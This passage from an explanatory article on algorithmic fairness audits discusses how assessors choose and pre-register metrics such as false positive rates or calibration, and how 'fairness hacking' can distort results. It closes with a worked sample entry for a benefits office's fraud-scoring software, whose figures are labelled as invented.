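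Other changes wouldn't require lawmakers to agree on how much inequality is acceptable. Wright and colleagues would define coverage by the software's purpose, so that an employer couldn't avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives the software's output. They also recommend, as do Gerchick and colleagues, a central public collection of audits in a standard format. That would make it harder to remove a bad result unnoticed and let a regulator quickly see who had missed a year's audit.

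Lawmakers elsewhere have been slow to copy the city's metric. According to Cunningham and Witt, Connecticut's 2026 law on automated employment decisions draws on Local Law 144 but requires employers to notify people about the tools instead of auditing them. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so from October 2027 employers will have a reason to test their software. They can choose their own metric and don't have to publish the result.

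## How should an assessor choose, record and defend a metric?

An assessor should choose the metric that best tracks the harm at stake, record the choice before seeing any results, and publish enough figures for others to work out what a different metric would have shown. The laws mostly leave the choice open, so the assessor must be able to explain it to an authority, a court or an applicant who would have preferred another metric.

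### From a purpose to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose two steps. First, the assessor asks what purpose the concept of fairness serves in a particular setting, and uses the answer to pick a "conception", a more specific account of what fairness means there. Then the assessor works out what matters under that conception and finds a way to measure it.

In one of their examples, a bank uses software to approve loans. They apply the philosopher John Rawls's view that social inequalities should benefit the worst-off, so the bank should focus on the mistake that most harms the worst-off group. They think this mistake is approving a loan that the borrower can't repay. If approval is the positive result, that is a false positive, so the bank should compare false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, the worst mistake may be a false negative, because the patient goes without treatment. A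 hospital applying the same view would then compare false negative rates.

The second step is weaker in the loan example than it looks. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants in one group would default, and 100 of 1,000 in another. If the bank wrongly approves 20% of the would-be defaulters in each group, the false positive rates are equal, but it makes 80 harmful loans in the first group and 20 in the second. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that Rawls cared about how well off the worst-off group is, rather than about equal rates. They keep the statistical metric partly because developers can build it into training, but an assessor doesn't train the model and could estimate the financial harm directly. In addition, the simulation they cite, by Liu and colleagues, equalised true positive rates, not false positive rates.

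For jobs, Rawls put fair equality of opportunity ahead of the welfare of the worst-off. A candidate's social background should then have no effect on her chances. This calls for a causal metric, such as whether the decision would change if only her background were different. A hiring lottery would also pass that test, but few people would call it fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would therefore also measure whether the people selected go on to do the job well. In most cases, they don't expect a single metric to capture a concept like fairness.

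Baumann and Loi distinguish two kinds of solidarity in insurance. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares everyone's risks, as in many health insurance schemes, so everyone should pay the same premium. Under "chance solidarity", only people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Suppose one group of drivers costs an insurer an average of €400 each a year, and another costs €600. If everyone pays €500, the premiums meet demographic parity, but each driver in the first group pays €100 towards the second group's higher risk. Chance solidarity leads to sufficiency instead, meaning that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. Sometimes the law limits the choice. Since *Test-Achats*, EU insurers can't charge women and men different premiums just because their average claims differ.

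The method doesn't settle which conception is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say the purpose of fairness is to promote social harmony and trust, but supporters of either kind of solidarity could appeal to that purpose. They expect such disagreements to continue and advise assessors to state which conception they adopted and why. Stating the reason is useful because critics can then challenge it as well as the formula.

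At the benefits office, the main harm is a needless investigation. If the office believes that an honest person's risk of being investigated shouldn't depend on her group, it should compare false positive rates, which were 17.5% and 6.7% in the opening example. If it believes that needless investigations should fall on groups in proportion to their size, it should divide each group's needless investigations by the number of people in the group, as Amsterdam did, which gives 14% and 6%.

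### Whether calibration or error rates express fairness

Philosophers disagree about whether some of these metrics measure fairness at all. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that a fair system might always have to meet. In Hedden's thought experiment, everyone holds a coin with its exact chance of landing heads printed on it, and an algorithm uses that number to predict the result. The people are in two rooms. Here is a version with round figures:

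| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads more often than not | 50, with a chance of 80% | 50, with a chance of 60% |
| Everyone else | 50, with a chance of 20% | 50, with a chance of 40% |
| Expected tails | 50 | 50 |
| Tails that the algorithm predicted as heads | 10 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |

The false positive rate is twice as high in room 2, but it's hard to say that the algorithm treated anyone there unfairly, because it used each person's true chance and ignored the room. If it treated no one unfairly, unequal error rates can't be unfair in themselves.

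One reply is that no real score gives anyone's exact chance. A fraud model may make more mistakes about one group because the office holds worse data on it, which can't happen with the coins. The groups in the rooms also have no history of mistreatment. The thought experiment therefore shows that a gap in error rates isn't always unfair, but a gap can still be a good reason to look for unfairness.

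Deborah Hellman argues for using error rates because equal predictive accuracy mostly concerns what to believe about people, while fairness concerns how to treat them. If an office makes relatively more false positives in one group and more false negatives in another, it may be treating a needless investigation as less serious when it happens to someone in the first group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, consider this view compatible with the coin argument, because Hellman doesn't claim that fairness always requires equal error rates.

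Defenders of calibration answer that a single threshold gives the two mistakes the same relative weight for everyone. If the score is calibrated and the threshold is 70, the office investigates anyone whose claim has at least a 70% chance of being false, whatever their group. Equalising the error rates would usually require a different threshold for each group. This argument is strong only when the office has reliable records for both groups.

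Loi and Heitz argue that calibration matters only in some settings. They adopt a definition under which wrongful discrimination usually involves treating people worse because of their group, in a way that leaves the group worse off. In one of their cases, people receive recommendations based on scores that aren't equally reliable for both groups, and one group ends up worse off. In another, the scores are also unequally reliable, but the error rates are equal and using the scores harms neither group.

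An assessor can choose a metric by asking who uses the score and for what. If inspectors see only a flag, error rates measure the harm more directly than calibration does. If they also see the score and investigate people who score 95 more aggressively than people who score 75, an inflated score harms the applicant directly, and the office should test calibration as well.

### How a free choice can be abused

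Reasonable people can defend several metrics, which makes it easy to pick one for the wrong reason. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) distinguish between searching across metrics for a convenient result and searching across groups for one. They trained a model on US survey data to predict how much healthcare people would use, then calculated 12 metrics. The model was biased against Black people by eight of the metrics and against white people by the other four, so a developer could have reported whichever result was convenient.

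One simulation of the search across groups used 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time. The simulation favoured no one, but some groups still showed large gaps by chance. Someone could have picked one of those groups to argue that the algorithm discriminated, or a group with no gap to argue that it didn't.

Widening the confidence intervals when testing many groups usually protects against such false alarms, but it can also hide a real gap. In the healthcare data, the true positive rates of Black and white people differed by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After Meding and Hagendorff corrected for all 134 attributes in the data, the interval included zero. A company that wanted to hide an inconvenient result could therefore add dozens of irrelevant comparisons and truthfully report that the gap was no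 longer significant.

Assessors have similar freedom in choosing a threshold. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate applicants for teaching jobs, which group did better depended on the rating that counted as a success.

A provider can also search across models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports on training many models on small samples and evaluating them on the full data. On many datasets, the gap in selection rates varied much more from model to model than accuracy did. Retraining can therefore produce a less discriminatory model that is about as accurate, and a provider should look for one.

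The search becomes misleading when the provider uses the same data to choose the model and to report its gap. Suppose a provider trains 20 models that all have a real gap of 5 points, and measures each gap with a margin of error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.3 points on average. The provider could honestly report that figure to a customer, who would get a model with a real gap of 5 points. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) makes a similar point about US lawsuits, where a claimant may propose an alternative model. Someone can always find a model that looks good on existing data but isn't a realistic alternative, so a court needs results on data that nobody used to build the model.

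### Fixing the choice and opening it to others

The simplest remedy is to write down the metric before the test. Meding and Hagendorff also recommend fixing the groups in advance and registering the plan with a neutral party, as medical researchers do before a trial. The office's plan should also name the outcome, threshold, test data and tolerance, since any of these can change the result. If an analyst later notices a gap for a group that wasn't in the plan, the office should still report it, label it as exploratory, and check it on new data.

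An office can fix its metric early and still choose a bad one. If it already knows its base rates, it can guess which metric will make it look good, so the plan also needs to give a reason for the choice. If the office later finds a genuine mistake in the plan, such as a false claim that inspectors recorded twice, it should be able to correct the plan, as long as it keeps the original version and reports results under both.

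Deciding whether to report several metrics is harder. Meding and Hagendorff worry that contradictory results can make any fairness problem look relative, and suggest reporting only metrics with a sound justification. But they also see an argument for showing all of them, because this exposes hidden moral assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to use one metric to decide whether the office can launch the system, and to publish the four counts in the confusion matrix for each group. Anyone can then calculate the other metrics at the threshold used. For very small groups, the office may have to withhold some counts or make them less precise to protect privacy.

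Each result needs an uncertainty interval, and the office should also consider whether the gap is large enough to matter. Meding and Hagendorff give the example of two groups of adults whose average heights differ by 1 mm. With enough people measured, the difference would be statistically significant, but it would make no practical difference.

Affected people can help choose the metric without learning the formulas. The office could ask former applicants how an investigation affected them, how long they could manage without payments, and whether they minded the visit more than the delay. Experts may not know this, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that methods based on expert panels leave open how the experts should justify their choice. An office could select participants to suit itself, just as it could with metrics, so it should record how it chose the participants and any advice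 it rejected, including advice not to use the software at all.

An outside reviewer should see the plan before the results and have enough access to repeat the calculation. Meding and Hagendorff note that fairness hacking is difficult to detect when the algorithm is proprietary. The reviewer also needs the right to publish its findings, so that the office can't withhold a bad result, as some employers in New York City did.

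When a provider has searched across models, the reviewer should ask how many it tried and which data it used to test the one it chose. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* offers a rule for when to stop searching. After training each new model, the provider estimates an upper limit on the likely gain from another round of training, and stops once that limit falls below a level it has set. This gives the provider some evidence that it searched long enough, at least among models of the same kind.

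### What technical standards add

ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 international guidance on AI impact assessments, helps an organisation decide when to assess a system, whom to involve and what to document. It does not set a fairness metric or a tolerance, so an organisation that follows it still has to make every choice described above.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias, to support the AI Act. Following such a standard gives providers a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, so an assessor should check for that before relying on a provider's claim to follow it. Meding expects standardisation to clarify some of the Act's provisions on bias. But a standard for all high-risk systems has to cover exam marking, hiring and border control, and a single tolerance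 is unlikely to suit them all. The standard could more usefully require providers to justify their metric, report intervals and test on separate data.

In an academic paper on the AI Act, Mantelero doubts that technical standards can settle how a system affects fundamental rights, because the effects depend so much on context. That seems right for deciding how large a gap is acceptable, as the same gap does more harm if a flag stops someone's payments than if it leads to a phone call. It is less convincing for calculations, since a standard could define a false positive rate and the way to handle missing outcomes without setting a limit on the gap.

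### From evidence to a rating

Some methods for fundamental rights impact assessments end with a numerical score for each right, and others with a rating in words. Mantelero also wrote the May 2026 guidance note for EU-funded researchers, which uses four levels: low, medium, high and very high. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note rates each right separately and gives no numerical scores. The assessor judges four things:

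| What the assessor rates | What it means | What the benefits office could use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | False positive rates of 17.5% and 6.7% |
| Exposure | How many people it could reach | 1,680 and 720 honest applicants a year |
| Gravity | How bad the harm is | How long payments stop, and what applicants say about it |
| Effort | How hard it is to overcome or reverse | Time to appeal, and whether back payments make up for the loss |

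The assessor combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity, then combines likelihood and severity into an overall rating for that right. A fairness metric helps only with likelihood, so even with a very precise metric, the assessor needs other evidence for severity.

The note doesn't average ratings across rights. If the office's software posed a low risk to four rights and a very high risk to non-discrimination, scoring the levels from 1 to 4 would give an average of 1.6, between low and medium. This average would hide the problem the office most needs to fix. Such scores would also treat the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high, and there is no reason to think they are equal.

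Words can be applied inconsistently too, since one assessor could call a false positive rate of 17.5% medium and another could call it high. The office can reduce this problem by setting its own boundaries before the test, for example by treating any rate above 10% as high. It must also decide which right a figure concerns. If the false positive rate were 17.5% in both groups, just as many honest people in group A would lose payments, which would still be a problem for their right to social assistance. But the risk to non-discrimination would be lower, because the gap between the groups would be gone.

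The template from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers, has a table for each of these ratings, followed by tables for managing the risk. According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the authority and Mantelero tested the underlying model on real cases in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare services. The Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it. The Catalan authority recommends that a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management carry out the assessment.

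*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes free software that the authority released in October 2026 to guide users through the process. The user rates the risk to each right, enters measures to reduce it, and gets a recalculated "residual" risk. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. An office could therefore enter "second check by an inspector" and lower its rating from high to medium without any evidence that the check works. It should lower the rating only after a trial in which the second inspector cleared more of the honest people in both groups.

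Mantelero's method also includes factors that may legally exclude a risk, such as a competing interest that the law recognises. Here, the office would probably cite fraud prevention. The office should keep this argument separate from the rating, because a good reason for a system doesn't make the harm less likely or severe.

### A sample entry

All figures in the following example entry are invented. The benefits office set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in false positive rates. In the opening example, the gap was 10.8 points at a threshold of 70, so the office raised the threshold to 80. Because it chose the new threshold after seeing those results, it tested again on the next month's 2,000 applications, all of which inspectors checked. The software wrongly flagged 52 of 800 honest applicants in group A and 36 of 900 in group B.

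| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Right | Non-discrimination |
| Harm | A needless investigation, during which payments stop |
| Deciding metric | Difference in false positive rates between groups A and B at a threshold of 80 |
| Reason | An honest applicant's risk of investigation should not depend on her group |
| Plan fixed | Before the second test; the outside reviewer holds a copy |
| Also reported | All four counts for each group; flags went to 16.2% of group A and 8.6% of group B |
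| Main objection | Group A still faces more investigations overall, and its higher base rate may partly reflect past inspections |
| Cost of the new threshold | The software finds 160 of 300 false claims, compared with 200 of 300 at a threshold of 70 |
| Rating | Likelihood medium, severity high |

The office then lists what it knows and what it still has to find out. Each owner has the power to act on the result.

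| Status | Quantity | Result or forecast | Tolerance | Owner | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established before release | Effect of changing only the recorded sex or age in a file | No score changed in 2,000 files | No change | Provider | New software version |
| Established before release | Gap in false positive rates in the test month | 2.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.6) | 5 points | Head of office | New threshold or software version |
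| Holds if false and correct claims in each group look the same to the software as before | Gap in false positive rates after launch | 2.5 points, even if base rates change | 5 points | Head of office | Selection rate outside 14–19% in group A or 6–11% in group B for two months running |
| Holds if base rates also stay near 20% and 10% | Share of flags that are correct | 68% in group A, 58% in group B | At least 50% in each group | Head of inspections | Below 50% in either group over a quarter |
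| To be measured in use | False positive rates, from inspections and a random sample of unflagged applications | 6.5% and 4% | A gap of 5 points and a ratio of 2 | Head of office | Either limit exceeded in a quarter; the office suspends the score |
| To be measured in use | Share of wrongly flagged people whom inspectors fully investigate | No forecast | A gap of 10 points between groups | Head of inspections | Limit exceeded in a quarter |
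| To be measured in use | Payment delay for people whom inspectors clear | No forecast | 10 working days | Head of payments | Any longer delay |
| To be measured in use | False positive rates by ethnic origin, from counts by the national statistics office | No data yet | A gap of 5 points | Head of office | Limit exceeded, or no counts within six months of launch |

The ranges for the selection rates allow each group's base rate to move by 5 points in either direction. If a rate falls outside its range, the office investigates a sample of applications to find out what changed, because the rate alone doesn't prove that the software has become less fair.

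The office added a limit on the ratio because a 5-point gap can be large when both rates are low. In the test, honest people in group A were 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The test produced only 88 wrong flags, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.5. The office would therefore be launching the system without knowing whether it meets the limit of 2.
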